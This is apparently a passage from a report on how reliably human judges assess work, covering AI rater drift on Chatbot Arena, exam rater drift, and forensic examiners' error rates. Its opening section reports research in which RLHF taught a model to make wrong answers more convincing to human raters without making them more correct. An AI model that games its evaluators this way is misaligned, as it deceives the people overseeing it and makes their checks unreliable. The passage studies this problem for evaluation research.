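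The errors described so far were accidents, and the system's developer did nothing to make them hard to see. That changes when a developer trains a system on people's verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people indicate which outputs they prefer, and training makes similar outputs more likely. If people can recognise correct work, this training should make the system correct more often. If they can't, the training rewards whatever made them think the work was correct.

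*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested how well people judged a model's answers when they had limited time to check each one. The researchers compared the model before and after RLHF on reading questions and programming problems for which they knew the right answers. Approval rose by 9.4% and 6.0% in two versions of the question task and by 14.3% in programming, but correctness barely rose. After RLHF, people accepted a larger share of the wrong answers, and on the question task they accepted more wrong answers with 100% confidence.

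The researchers also trained a model with an accurate measure of correctness instead of the imperfect reward, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. The damage therefore came from rewarding something that only partly matched correctness, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Training a model on human approval can quickly make its raters' measured error rates out of date. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55%. After the developer trains the model on approval, half of its answers are still correct, but raters now approve 58% of the wrong ones, and overall approval rises to 69%. If the developer corrects that figure with the raters' old error rates, the developer will estimate that 78% of the answers are correct.

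Training on approval, as in RLHF, resembles Pavão's hand-picking of the most realistic Midjourney images, but the selection is repeated many times and the model retains the result. A developer can also select among a model's outputs when it is in use. For one version of GDPval, OpenAI had GPT-5 attempt a task four times and then judge which attempt to use. If such a judge misses the same kinds of errors as human graders, it will tend to pick the attempt whose errors the graders are least likely to notice.

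Later work shows how much presentation can matter to experts, though it doesn't isolate the effect of training. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling the model to check its layout and its facts. The squares disappeared, and experts preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. Some of the gain may have come from fewer factual errors. But formatting errors had been the main reason GPT-5's work lost to the human professional's, and a developer can remove those without making the calculations more accurate.

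The models in the 2024 experiment are long out of date, and its raters had less time than GDPval's, so we can't use its figures to estimate how often a 2026 model would mislead an expert who had an hour. GDPval, HealthBench, the study of *Nature* reviews and Epoch's reports don't fill this gap, because they all grade finished systems. The 2024 experiment compared the same model before and after RLHF, with known right answers. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an expert missed an error because of RLHF or because the error was hard to spot.

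Someone who already knows where the errors are can find out why an expert misses them by changing one condition at a time. If the same expert catches more errors in a day than in an hour, lack of time was part of the problem. If the expert does better with a patient's full history, or a colleague from the right subfield does better in the same hour, lack of knowledge was part of the problem. To test the effect of training, the expert would have to check equally serious errors from the model before and after RLHF, with the same time and information. If the expert caught a smaller share of the errors from the later version, that would mean training had made them more convincing. Extra time might then help very little if the expert spent it rereading a persuasive explanation, but more if the expert ran the model's code.

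## Do judges' standards move as systems improve?

Most studies of human judges collect each verdict once, so they can't show whether the same person would give the same verdict a year later. People who get used to better AI systems may come to expect more, and their ratings of an unchanged system would then fall. Users often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes they are right, because companies can change a model without changing its name. To find out whether judges' standards have changed, researchers need people to keep judging an unchanged system without knowing which system it is.

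Chatbot Arena (Arena's name at the time) collected verdicts of this kind by accident. A visitor compared two anonymous models' answers to a request and voted that the left one was better, the right one was better, they tied, or both were bad. The site named the models only after the vote. Most names belonged to fixed versions, which were either dated releases that vendors publish as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or models with downloadable weights. Other names could refer to a model that its maker kept updating. Chen and colleagues kept only the votes between two fixed versions, leaving 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs from May 2023 to August 2024.

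### Harsher votes on unchanged models

Across all votes on the site, voters called both answers bad about as often in August 2024 (20.6% of the time) as in May 2023 (19.4%), even though the models had improved a lot. An average model from August 2024 would score about 78% against an average one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. If voters had kept the same standards and asked similar questions, they should have rejected fewer answers.

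Chen and colleagues removed the effect of better models by comparing each pair only with itself:

chance of a "both are bad" vote = the pair's own level + *β* × months since May 2023

The first term accounts for how good the two models are. Weak pairs have a higher level than strong pairs, but this difference doesn't affect *β*, which measures only how verdicts on the same pair change over time. The estimate of *β* was 1.71 percentage points a month, on an average of 17.1%. It was 1.91 for 2024 alone, which had 92% of the votes.

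Most pairs met for only a few months, so these figures depend on linking many short, overlapping records. A simpler check uses the fourteen pairs that had at least fifty votes in both May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The rejection rate rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall, or about 1.5 points a month. Among pairs with votes spread over at least six months, the estimate was only 1.10 points a month, so it is clear that rejections rose but less certain how fast.

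The extra rejections replaced votes for a winner, and the share of ties hardly changed. When voters picked a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, and that share showed no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). If voters had simply become careless, that share should have fallen towards half.

### What else could have changed

More rejections of an unchanged pair could still have causes other than the voters' standards. People might have asked harder questions, companies might have run the same model with different settings, the site might have redesigned its page, or fussier people might have arrived. Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in ways that should weaken or remove each of these influences:

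| Rival explanation | Check | Rise that remained (points a month) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder questions | Adjust for language, subject, difficulty and length of conversation | 1.57 |
| Harder questions | Use only easy English requests with a single turn | 1.30 |
| Different settings | Use only dated OpenAI and Anthropic releases | 1.41 |
| Different settings | Use only models whose answers kept the same length | 1.16 |
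| New page design | Compare votes only within periods between page changes | 1.03 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves | 1.90 |
| Different voters | Compare each voter with themselves on the same pair | 2.30 |

The researchers checked answer length because a new hidden instruction or output limit would usually change how much a model writes. For the page design, they also looked for sudden jumps in rejections at the eleven biggest changes. The jumps were no larger on average than at 36 ordinary dates.

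The same-voter results matter most because they show that individual voters became harsher. A change in who votes can also lower ratings, as often happens when an ordinary product's early enthusiasts give way to a more sceptical public. Newcomers were harsher too, and their first vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers for each month later that they cast it. Seeing a strong model didn't make the next vote harsher, so the change looks gradual, as if people had formed a general sense of what AI can do from everything they had used. But nobody recorded what else the voters had used. The average quality of Arena's models rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well.

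A "voter" in these data is a network address. A whole office can share one address, so part of the change within a "voter" may come from different people. One person can also use several addresses.

The checks on questions also can't account for requests about recent events. The log labels requests by things like language, code and difficulty, but it doesn't include their text or mark which ones are about recent events. A frozen model has no information about events after its training, so it would do worse on such requests every month, regardless of who was voting. This probably affects too few requests to explain the whole rise, but it could explain some of it.

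Even if the voters did change, we can't tell how from their votes. People reject both answers when even the better one looks too poor to accept. They do this more often if they demand more, but also if they look more closely and notice more flaws. In signal-detection terms, the voters may have moved their criterion or gained sensitivity. The false-alarm rate would help separate the two, but Arena's votes have no ground truth, so nobody can measure it. The votes also stop in August 2024, so we don't know whether standards have kept rising since.

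### Correcting the drift with frozen references

The rise was similar for most models, so it can be corrected for. Chen and colleagues tested a correction on eighteen fixed models, each with at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For each model, they used only the pairs that didn't include it to estimate how far rejections had risen by each month. They then subtracted that rise from the votes on the model's own pairs and checked whether a trend remained. They left the model's own votes out of the estimate so that the correction couldn't remove the trend just by being fitted to those votes.

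Suppose voters reject both answers in 15% of a chatbot's contests in January and in 23% of its contests against the same opponents in June. Over the same months, rejections of the *frozen references*, which are pairs of unchanged models that don't include the chatbot, rise from 12% to 19%. Subtracting that 7-point rise from the chatbot's 8-point rise leaves only 1 point unexplained. If rejections of the references had risen by just 2 points, 6 points would be unexplained, and the chatbot's maker would have good reason to investigate.

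Before the correction, rejections rose significantly for seventeen of the eighteen models, and the average trend was +1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average trend was +0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a downward trend, so the correction works well on average but can be wrong for a particular model.

Subtracting percentage points also assumes that a change in standards adds about the same number of points for every system. This was roughly true on Arena, where rejections rose by 1.63 points a month for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third. But it can't be true for a system that almost everybody accepts. On a bell curve, a shift that raises one system's rejection rate from 15% to 23% would raise another's from 2% to only 4%, and subtracting 8 points would give the second system a negative rate. The references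 therefore need to be about as good as the system under test. As systems improve, evaluators have to add newer references while the old ones are still in use, so they can link the two sets.

A model frozen in 2024 also can't show whether judges can see the flaws in a 2026 system. It can only show whether they have changed how they treat the kinds of flaws the 2024 model has.

Frozen models still receive new requests, so Chen and colleagues suggest also saving complete requests and answers as a stricter reference. They advise platforms to publish both corrected and uncorrected figures. If people need more from AI than they used to, a company will want to know that they are less satisfied, even if its model hasn't changed.

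### Rescoring old work

Exam boards have a similar problem, because a pupil's mark shouldn't depend on the year the answers were scored. TIMSS, an international test of mathematics and science, keeps the same scoring guide when it repeats a question in a later round, according to *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS* (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024). But scorers may start to apply the same guide differently, which is known as *rater drift*. Boards can detect it by *trend scoring*, in which current scorers mark a sample of old answers and the board compares their marks with the originals.

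NAEP, the US National Assessment of Educational Progress, does this for individual questions. Its technical documentation page *t statistics*, last updated in 2009, explains that supervisors divided the average difference between new and old marks by its standard error. If the result fell outside the range from −1.5 to 1.5, scorers stopped work until the trainer and supervisor agreed on a remedy, usually discussion or retraining. With large samples, this rule raises a false alarm about 15% of the time.

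Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) explain in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* that if the marks for a question have drifted badly, a board may have to treat the question as new or drop it. They also show that the choice of old scripts to rescore can make scorers appear to have drifted. In their example, scripts are marked 1 or 2, and the new scorers give each mark to half of the scripts, whatever the old mark was. If the board picks fifty old 1s and fifty old 2s, the average stays at 1.5 and the scorers seem unchanged. If it picks ten 1s and ninety 2s, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5 and the scorers look stricter. If it picks eighty 1s and twenty 2s, the average rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient.

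An AI company would make the same mistake if it asked raters to re-rate only answers they had once rejected. Some of those rejections were flukes, so the raters would seem to have become more lenient. A random sample avoids this, and Li and Brown (2013) used random samples in *A Trend-Scoring Study for the TOEFL iBT Speaking and Writing Sections*. Donoghue and Sgammato's solution is to take old scripts with the same first mark and compare their new marks with the marks a second scorer gave at the time.

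Exam boards can also adjust an examiner's marks. If the examiner is consistently too harsh, the board can add marks to bring the scripts into line with a senior examiner's marking, according to *How effective is fast and automated feedback to examiners* (2009). This doesn't work if the examiner's standard changes partway through, which feedback can cause.

Having several people score the same new work can correct for differences between them, but not for a change that they share. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, analysed 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI agent. One reviewer scored interviews throughout the period, from March to August 2026. A second joined in May and gave scores 0.79 standard deviations lower for interviews from the same batches. They disagreed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and agreed about whether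 the video had frozen. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month because the second reviewer's lower scores hid the improvement. After adjusting for the difference between reviewers, Zhang and Esposito found a rise of 0.102 standard deviations a month.

However, the scores would also have risen if both reviewers had gradually become more lenient. A fall in interview-related support tickets suggests that the agent did improve, but doesn't show by how much. Having both reviewers rescore some of the March recordings in August would have checked their standards more directly.

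### When scientists rated the same idea twice

A reference has to be measured precisely enough to be useful. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 scientists at Duke University to rate seven research ideas from 0 to 10 in each of two rounds, a median of 23 days apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI system. The seventh was the same in both rounds and came from a published paper in the scientist's field, presented in the same format as the AI ideas. The scientists didn't know that one idea would return. Between rounds, the researchers used the first ratings to adjust how the system chose its best ideas.

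The scientists scored the AI system's ideas 0.29 points higher in the second round than in the first, but their scores for an idea that was the same in both rounds also rose, by 0.44 points. Subtracting each scientist's change on the unchanged idea turns the system's gain into a loss of 0.156 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the system appeared to improve because the scientists' standards had shifted.

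That conclusion is too strong. The 0.44-point rise could easily be chance (*p* = 0.12), and the 95% confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to +0.45, which includes both no gain and the full 0.29 points. Individual ratings were so noisy that a scientist's score for the same idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to show confidently that their opinion had changed. Because each person rated only one idea twice, much of this noise ends up in the correction. In a smaller test, 24 other people rated all seven ideas twice, and their scores rose by an average of 0.13 points, which could also be chance.

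If the Duke scientists' standards changed at all, they became more lenient, while Arena's voters became harsher. So an evaluator can't correct for changing standards by assuming that they rise at some typical rate.

### What a verdict means after the line moves

A change in standards alters what a verdict is worth, even if the judge is just as able to see flaws as before. Take a judge with *d'* = 2 who moves the line from 1 to 1.5 and so flags only items that look worse than before:

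| | Line at 1 | Line at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 7% |
| How many times likelier a flag is on a flawed item than on a sound one | about 5 | about 10 |
| How many times likelier a pass is on a sound item than on a flawed one | about 5 | about 3 |
| Right overall, if half the items are flawed | 84% | 81% |

A flag is now stronger evidence of a flaw, but a pass is weaker evidence that an item is sound. If one item in ten is flawed, the chance that a flagged item is flawed rises from 37% to 53%. Overall accuracy falls by only three points in the table, so someone who tracks only accuracy might not notice that flags and passes now mean something different.

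If Arena's voters simply began to demand more, their standard for an acceptable answer moved in the opposite direction, and a rejection in 2024 is weaker evidence of a serious flaw than one in 2023. If they became better at noticing flaws, a 2024 rejection could be equally strong evidence or stronger. A developer who doesn't know which explanation is right may be mixing different standards by training a model on "acceptable" and "unacceptable" labels from both years.

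In Thompson's fingerprint model, lowering the threshold for declaring a match sharply weakens an identification as evidence that two prints match. Moving the threshold from 2.97 to 2 raises the share of non-matching prints that examiners wrongly identify from about 0.15% to about 2.2%. Examiners already correctly identify most matching prints, so that share can't rise nearly as much.

Thompson mainly worries that examiners may lower their threshold for an identification after hearing something unrelated to the prints, such as that a suspect has confessed. This might even make the examiner right more often, if suspects who confess are usually guilty. But a jury that hears about both the confession and the identification will treat them as independent evidence, and so count the confession twice. A human grader who knows that an AI model leads the rankings could make a similar mistake by giving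 it the benefit of the doubt. A buyer who saw both the ranking and the grade would then think that the grade confirmed the ranking.

### When a comparison is safer than a grade

A judge can pick the better of two answers without drawing a line between sound and flawed, so a change in standards need not affect the choice. In the bell-curve model, a judge with *d'* = 2 who sees one flawed and one sound item side by side picks the sound one 92% of the time, wherever the line would have been. Comparisons are therefore safer for ranking models over a long period, but they don't protect against a loss of sensitivity. If *d'* falls to 1, the judge picks the sound item only 76% of the time.

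Comparisons on Arena weren't perfectly stable either. In 2023 the stronger model's share of decisive votes fell by as much as 9.4 points before levelling off, although the early months had few votes, covering a small set of models. Rising standards can also affect this share indirectly, by changing which pairs get a decisive vote. If voters reject more pairs outright and those pairs are mostly close, the stronger model will win a larger share of the rest, even if neither model has changed.

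A bigger limitation of comparisons is that one answer can beat another when both are bad. A model that wins 70% of its contests might give acceptable answers nearly every time or hardly ever. Ratings based on comparisons have the same problem. They depend only on the differences between models, so they wouldn't change if every model became equally worse. On the scale that Chen and colleagues used, a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, and adding 100 points to every model would change none of the predicted results, so they had to set the scale's level themselves by giving gpt-4-0613 a rating of 1,000.

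So a hospital can't use comparisons to determine whether an AI system's advice is safe to follow, and an auditor can't use them to determine whether a company should release the system. Comparing the system's work with a fixed example can help if experts have already judged the example good enough. GDPval similarly compares AI work with a professional's. But beating the professional shows that the AI's work is acceptable only if the professional's work was acceptable, and somebody has to judge that without a comparison.

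Chen and colleagues suggest always asking people separately which answer is better and whether each one is acceptable. An evaluator could then use the first judgment to rank the models and the second, corrected with frozen references, to track how often their answers are acceptable.

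## How accurate are forensic examiners, and what do their routine tests miss?

A court needs to know whether the suspect left the print at the scene, so a fingerprint examiner has to decide how similar two prints must be to count as a match, rather than just say which pairs look more alike. Researchers can measure how often these decisions are wrong by testing examiners on prints from known fingers, and they can test firearms examiners the same way with bullets fired from known guns.

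For about a century, hardly anybody tested forensic examiners' accuracy on a large scale. Some people claimed that fingerprint identification had a "zero error rate" when experienced examiners did it, according to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*. In 1993 the US Supreme Court listed a technique's error rate among the factors judges may consider when deciding whether to admit scientific evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to an American, and an internal committee later recommended testing examiners, according to the National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022). In 2009 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences reported that nobody had run a controlled study of how accurate fingerprint identification was.

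The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed the field again in 2016 and called for more *black-box studies*, which measure examiners' errors on items of known origin without examining how they reach their verdicts. PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as valid based on only two such studies (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025, *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*). It also warned that false matches were probably more common than many jurors would expect.

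### Rare false matches, common missed ones

The FBI and Noblis, a non-profit research organisation, ran the first large fingerprint study. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. Each pair had a latent print, the kind people leave by accident on things they touch, and a print taken from a known person. The non-matching pairs were hard because the researchers found them by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked similar. Examiners could reject the latent print as useless, or compare the two prints and report an identification, an exclusion or an inconclusive result.

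The examiners wrongly identified 6 of 4,083 non-matching pairs (0.1%) as matches and wrongly excluded 7.5% of matching pairs. Five examiners made all six false identifications, but 85% made at least one false exclusion. In a survey, 65% said they were unaware of ever having wrongly excluded a print since their training, and their answers didn't correlate with how many they wrongly excluded in the test. Many laboratories don't have a second examiner check exclusions, so an examiner may never hear about such a mistake.

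Part of the imbalance arises because examiners work in a culture that treats a false identification as much worse than a missed one, so they demand more evidence before they declare a match. The matching pairs also included more poor-quality prints.

These percentages measure how often examiners erred on pairs that the researchers already knew did or did not match. The National Institute of Justice instead describes them as error rates for the examiners' conclusions, saying that examiners were wrong once in every 1,000 times they declared a match and nearly 8 times in every 100 when they declared a non-match. There were 450 false exclusions and at most 4,077 correct ones, so about 10% of the exclusions were wrong, or more. That share would be different in casework, because it depends on how many of the pairs that examiners compare really match.

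About seven months later, the researchers gave 72 of the examiners 25 of the same fingerprint pairs again, without telling them the pairs were repeats. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2012) reports that examiners repeated 89% of their identifications and 90% of their exclusions. Most of the changed verdicts became inconclusive, and examiners changed their verdicts more often on pairs they had called difficult. Because the prints were the same, these changes give a rough estimate of how much verdicts vary from noise alone.

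On the retest, examiners repeated 30% of their false exclusions but none of their false identifications, although only four of those were retested. In the original study, no two examiners wrongly identified the same pair, so a second examiner who didn't know the first one's answer would have caught all six false identifications. A second examiner would also catch most false exclusions, but some matching pairs look so different that they mislead several people.

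### When the search system got better

Examiners often get candidates from a computer search for the prints on file that look most like the latent print. After the 2011 study, the FBI replaced its search system, IAFIS, with Next Generation Identification (NGI). A larger database and a better algorithm make a search more likely to find the right person's print, but also more likely to find a stranger's print that looks almost the same. This is the closest parallel in forensic science to judging fakes from a generator that keeps improving.

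One aim of the new study was to find out whether examiners' performance had changed, according to its call for volunteers, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023). In *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025) collected 14,224 answers from 156 examiners, using candidates that NGI had returned. Each examiner was assigned 80 non-matching pairs and 20 matching ones, and nobody told them the proportions.

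The two papers divide their errors by different totals. This table puts the error rates on roughly the same footing, as shares of the pairs that examiners thought worth comparing:

| | 2011 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Non-matching pairs wrongly identified | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Matching pairs wrongly excluded | 7.5% | 5% |
| Definite verdicts, as a share of all non-matching pairs | 71% | 70% |
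| Definite verdicts, as a share of all matching pairs | 37% | 67% |

The rate of false identifications looks higher in the newer study, but one participant made more than half of them. There were only about 20 false identifications among the 11,394 answers on non-matching pairs that To and Cuellar (2026) report in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. Without that participant, the rate would be about 0.1% or lower. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence of a rise. Examiners also don't seem to have avoided mistakes by declining to decide, since they gave a definite verdict on non-matching pairs about as often as in the earlier study.

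So more convincing non-matches need not produce more false matches. That is encouraging, but the study can't show that examiners' skill kept pace with the search system. The prints were different, and the matching ones were probably easier, because examiners reached a verdict on far more of them. The fall in false exclusions may have nothing to do with skill. Nobody gave the new group a set of the 2011 pairs, which could have served as a frozen reference. The participants also knew they were being tested. Some agencies had adopted precautions for NGI searches, and Hicklin and colleagues think these may be working, in which case an agency without them might do worse.

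The parallel with AI also has limits. A better search finds wrong candidates that look more like the right one, but examiners can still compare the same ridge features. A new AI system can make a kind of mistake that its judges have never seen. Developers also train AI systems on people's approval, whereas the FBI did not train NGI on examiners' verdicts.

Quigley-McBride and Blackall link very similar non-matching prints to higher error rates, and they cite research in which fingerprint examiners' error rates were above 15%. Vanderplas, Carriquiry and Hofmann (2024), in *Hidden multiple comparisons increase forensic error rates*, describe how searches that involve more comparisons can also produce more false matches, even if the error rate per comparison stays constant. At a false-match rate of 0.2% per comparison, an examiner who checks 20 non-matching candidates has about a 4% chance of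 wrongly identifying at least one, if the errors are independent.

### Bullets and cartridge cases

Firearms examiners similarly compare scratches and dents to decide whether two items came from the same gun. A gun's barrel marks each bullet, and other parts mark the cartridge case that the gun ejects.

Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, tested 173 US examiners on 8,640 comparisons. They chose steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns whose parts had mostly come off the production line one after another, so that different guns would leave similar marks. Even so, the estimated false-positive rates were 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The false-negative rates were 2.87% and 1.87%. (The whole project was larger: Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) count 20,130 comparisons, including those that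 tested whether examiners agreed with themselves and each other.)

The averages don't show how much examiners differed. About 80% of them made no errors on bullets, but one declared a match for 4 of the 18 non-matching bullet sets they received. Neither experience nor type of training predicted who would make errors. The participants were also volunteers, and examiners who doubt their own ability may be less likely to sign up. Another 83 people had expressed interest but didn't take part.

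Examiners answered "inconclusive" for 46% of the comparisons in the study, whereas firearms examiners surveyed by Scurich, Garrett and Thompson (2022) reported doing so for about 20% of comparisons in casework. The study's deliberately difficult material may explain the gap, but examiners may also be more cautious when they know they are being tested. The surveyed examiners estimated their profession's false-positive rate at 1%, although very few could name a study to support the figure.

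### The routine test that one in five failed

Large black-box studies are rare. Day to day, laboratories rely on *proficiency tests*, which their staff must take regularly for the laboratory to stay accredited. The best-known provider is Collaborative Testing Services (CTS). *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) reports that error rates on CTS's firearms tests are usually 1% or less, and that lawyers often cite those results in court. CTS itself says its tests don't establish an error rate for the profession.

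One reason for the low figures is that the tests are easy. Scurich and Albright report that the president of Collaborative Testing Services (CTS) has acknowledged commercial pressure to make them even easier. But CTS also says in its *AFTE PTRC Report Statement* (2024) that people often tell it proficiency tests aren't challenging enough to judge anyone's ability. It designed test 23-5262, sent out in October 2023, to be more like casework.

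Each participant received three bullets from a suspect's pistol, labelled item 1, and four bullets from a crime scene. None of the four matched. Items 2, 3 and 5 came from a second pistol with the same general pattern of grooves in its barrel. Item 4 came from a pistol with a visibly different kind of barrel. These are the answers from 280 participants:

| | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 5 | Items 2, 3 and 5 together | Item 4 |
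|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (wrong) | 57 | 51 | 53 | 161 | 1 |
| Elimination (right) | 88 | 92 | 92 | 272 | 275 |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 137 | 135 | 407 | 3 |

On the three hard items, 161 answers (19.2%) were false identifications. Sixty-one people made them, so at least 39 of those people must have misidentified all three bullets. A second independent examiner would have caught every false identification in the fingerprint studies, but here would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of making the same mistake.

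The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE, 2024) set up a committee to investigate. The committee found no sign that CTS had mixed up the bullets, concluded that the errors were real, and blamed them mostly on examiners' reasoning. Scurich and Albright think this puts too little blame on the test and the profession's habits.

### What was wrong with the test

The simplest problem with the test is that item 4 was too easy. Nearly everybody got it right, so a laboratory can learn almost nothing from it about which of its examiners are good. Including item 4 also lowers the group's false-identification rate from 19.2% to 14.5%, and more items like it would lower the rate further. A provider can therefore produce almost any error rate it likes by choosing the mix of items. For the same reason, 19.2% can't be taken as the error rate in casework. CTS says the test turned out harder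 than it intended.

Participants also didn't all take the same test. CTS can copy a fingerprint image perfectly, but it has to fire new bullets for every set, and the same gun can mark one bullet clearly and the next one faintly. An AFTE committee member bought two sets and found marks clear enough for a definite answer in only one. The committee also put ten sets through a scanner that scores the similarity of two bullets' surfaces from 0 to 1. The three crime-scene bullets from the second pistol scored 0.45 to 0.51 against each other in one set, but only 0.28 to 0.31 in another. In both sets, the three bullets from the suspect's pistol were hardly more similar to each other than to bullets from the second pistol.

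CTS knew which gun had fired each bullet, but it also used *consensus scoring*, which treats the most common answer as acceptable. It had first tried the test on three laboratories. They gave eight inconclusive answers and one elimination for the hard items, and CTS decided to accept both. By that standard, 81% of the answers to the hard items were acceptable, although only 32% correctly eliminated the suspect's gun.

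Consensus scoring has a practical justification, since examiners have no agreed measure of how much similarity is enough, and some laboratories forbid an elimination when two guns have the same general features. But if most examiners miss something, consensus scoring counts their mistake as correct. AFTE also objects that an unusually skilled examiner could lose marks for noticing a subtle difference. Scurich and Albright reject this objection, arguing that no empirical method can separate skilled examiners from unskilled ones. That seems too strong, because the test maker knows which gun fired every bullet, and with enough items, examiners who were consistently right would stand out.

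Many participants expected a match. AFTE's survey drew 119 usable replies, including 15 from people who had made a false identification. Thirteen of those 15 had misidentified item 2, and five of the 13 had assumed that the test must contain a match. An examiner with over 30 years' experience had made the same assumption in an earlier test that also produced many false positives. Casework can create this expectation too, because police forms sometimes include requests such as "Please match these bullets to this gun". A test that removes the expectation better measures examiners' skill at comparison, but it may underestimate how often they make mistakes in casework.

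Checks by colleagues didn't prevent the errors. Eleven of the 15 said that somebody verifies their conclusions on proficiency tests. AFTE interviewed two examiners who had made false identifications, and in both cases the verifier knew the first examiner's conclusion and approved it. Scurich and Albright report that in a European study of firearms casework, the odds that a verifier would disagree were five times higher when the verifier didn't know the first examiner's conclusion. Agreement from a verifier who knows that conclusion is therefore much weaker evidence, although the study doesn't show that blind verifiers were more accurate, because nobody knew the right answers in those cases. The same would apply when a second person grading AI output can see the first person's grade.

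### How careful people reached the wrong answer

The examiners' own accounts explain some things that the counts don't. One examiner had taken CTS tests since 1998 without ever reporting an error or an inconclusive result. The examiner spent nearly ten hours on this test and correctly noticed that items 2 and 3 matched each other well. Item 5 didn't seem to match them, so the examiner concluded that it came from a different gun, compared it with the suspect's bullets and declared a match. The examiner's laboratory fully accepted inconclusive answers, but the examiner felt that a proficiency test should have definite answers.

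Another examiner spent 32 hours on the comparisons over 45 days and planned to answer "inconclusive" for all three hard items. Three days before the deadline, the laboratory added a line to its quality manual requiring it to report inconclusive test results to its accreditation body as "unexpected". The examiner took this to mean that only a definite answer would pass and chose identification, the nearest one. The verifier also had doubts but had read the same line.

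The Association of Firearm and Tool Mark Examiners (AFTE) groups the causes of examiners' errors into three. Some examiners relied on expectations or rules instead of their own judgment. Some ran short of time, or didn't realize that a comparison was taking many hours because the marks were too poor. Others treated a lack of disagreement between marks as agreement. When two bullets have very few marks, a handful can line up by chance.

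AFTE also argues strongly against using the test to estimate an error rate for the whole profession. In the United States, 9.2% of participants made at least one false identification, compared with 51.2% elsewhere. Some people in the worse-performing groups may have been trainees, and CTS can't tell whether everyone who bought a test was a working examiner. The gap supports AFTE's view that the examiners and their laboratories affected the results, because uneven bullets alone could not explain it unless the worst sets mostly went abroad. But 9.2% is hardly reassuring when the profession usually reports an error rate of 1% or less, even considering that 9.2% is the share of people who made an error and the usual figure is the share of answers that were wrong.

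The two explanations are compatible. A poorly marked bullet makes it easier for an examiner to make a mistake, and a rule against answering "inconclusive" pushes the examiner to give a definite answer anyway. Earlier tests were too easy to reveal either problem.

### Is "inconclusive" a mistake?

Almost half the answers on the hard items were inconclusive, so the error rate depends heavily on how the scorer counts them. The firearms study of 173 examiners has the same problem. Of its 2,842 usable verdicts on non-matching bullets, 20 were identifications, 961 were eliminations and 1,861 were inconclusive.

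| Treatment of inconclusives | Test 23-5262, hard items | Firearms study, non-matching bullets |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as acceptable | 161 of 840 = 19% | 20 of 2,842 = 0.7% |
| Leave them out | 161 of 433 = 37% | 20 of 981 = 2% |
| Count them as errors | 568 of 840 = 68% | 1,881 of 2,842 = 66% |

(Scurich and Albright say that leaving them out would raise the test's rate to "as high as 35%", but the published counts give 37%.)

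Some people argue that an inconclusive answer is never an error because it makes no claim about which gun fired the bullet, so it can't contradict the facts. Sometimes it is also the only honest answer, and penalising it would lead more examiners to guess, as the one who misread the quality manual did. The table partly supports this view, because counting every inconclusive as an error makes the two groups of examiners look equally bad, although one made false identifications 27 times as often as the other.

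Critics, including Scurich, reply that refusing to decide is a mistake when the marks are good enough for a decision. If inconclusives always count as acceptable, an examiner can get a perfect score by never deciding anything. An inconclusive answer can also harm an innocent suspect, whose gun stays under suspicion when the examiner should have eliminated it. AFTE partly agrees. It says laboratories shouldn't accept inconclusive answers without question, but it doesn't explain how to tell which ones are justified.

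One possible test of an "inconclusive" answer is whether another examiner could decide. In a study of palm prints, when one examiner answered "inconclusive", another reached a definite verdict on the same comparison 61% of the time, according to Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*. The definite verdict may have been wrong, but the disagreement means that the prints alone didn't determine the answer.

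Khan and Carriquiry also looked at questions that examiners skipped. If examiners tend to skip the hard ones, the error rate on the questions they answer will understate their true error rate. Khan and Carriquiry's statistical models suggest that a reported rate of 0.4% could be at least 8.4% after accounting for skipped questions, and more than 28% if inconclusives also count as missing answers. These figures depend on assumptions about answers that nobody gave, and Khan and Carriquiry say that researchers need to release more data to settle the matter.

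Part of the dispute comes from using one number to measure two things. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, separate whether an examiner followed the method from how well the method distinguishes matching items from non-matching ones. If a laboratory forbids eliminations between similar guns, an examiner who answers "inconclusive" may be following the rules perfectly, but the rules still make the method worse at ruling out a gun that wasn't used.

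### Keeping the doubt in the data

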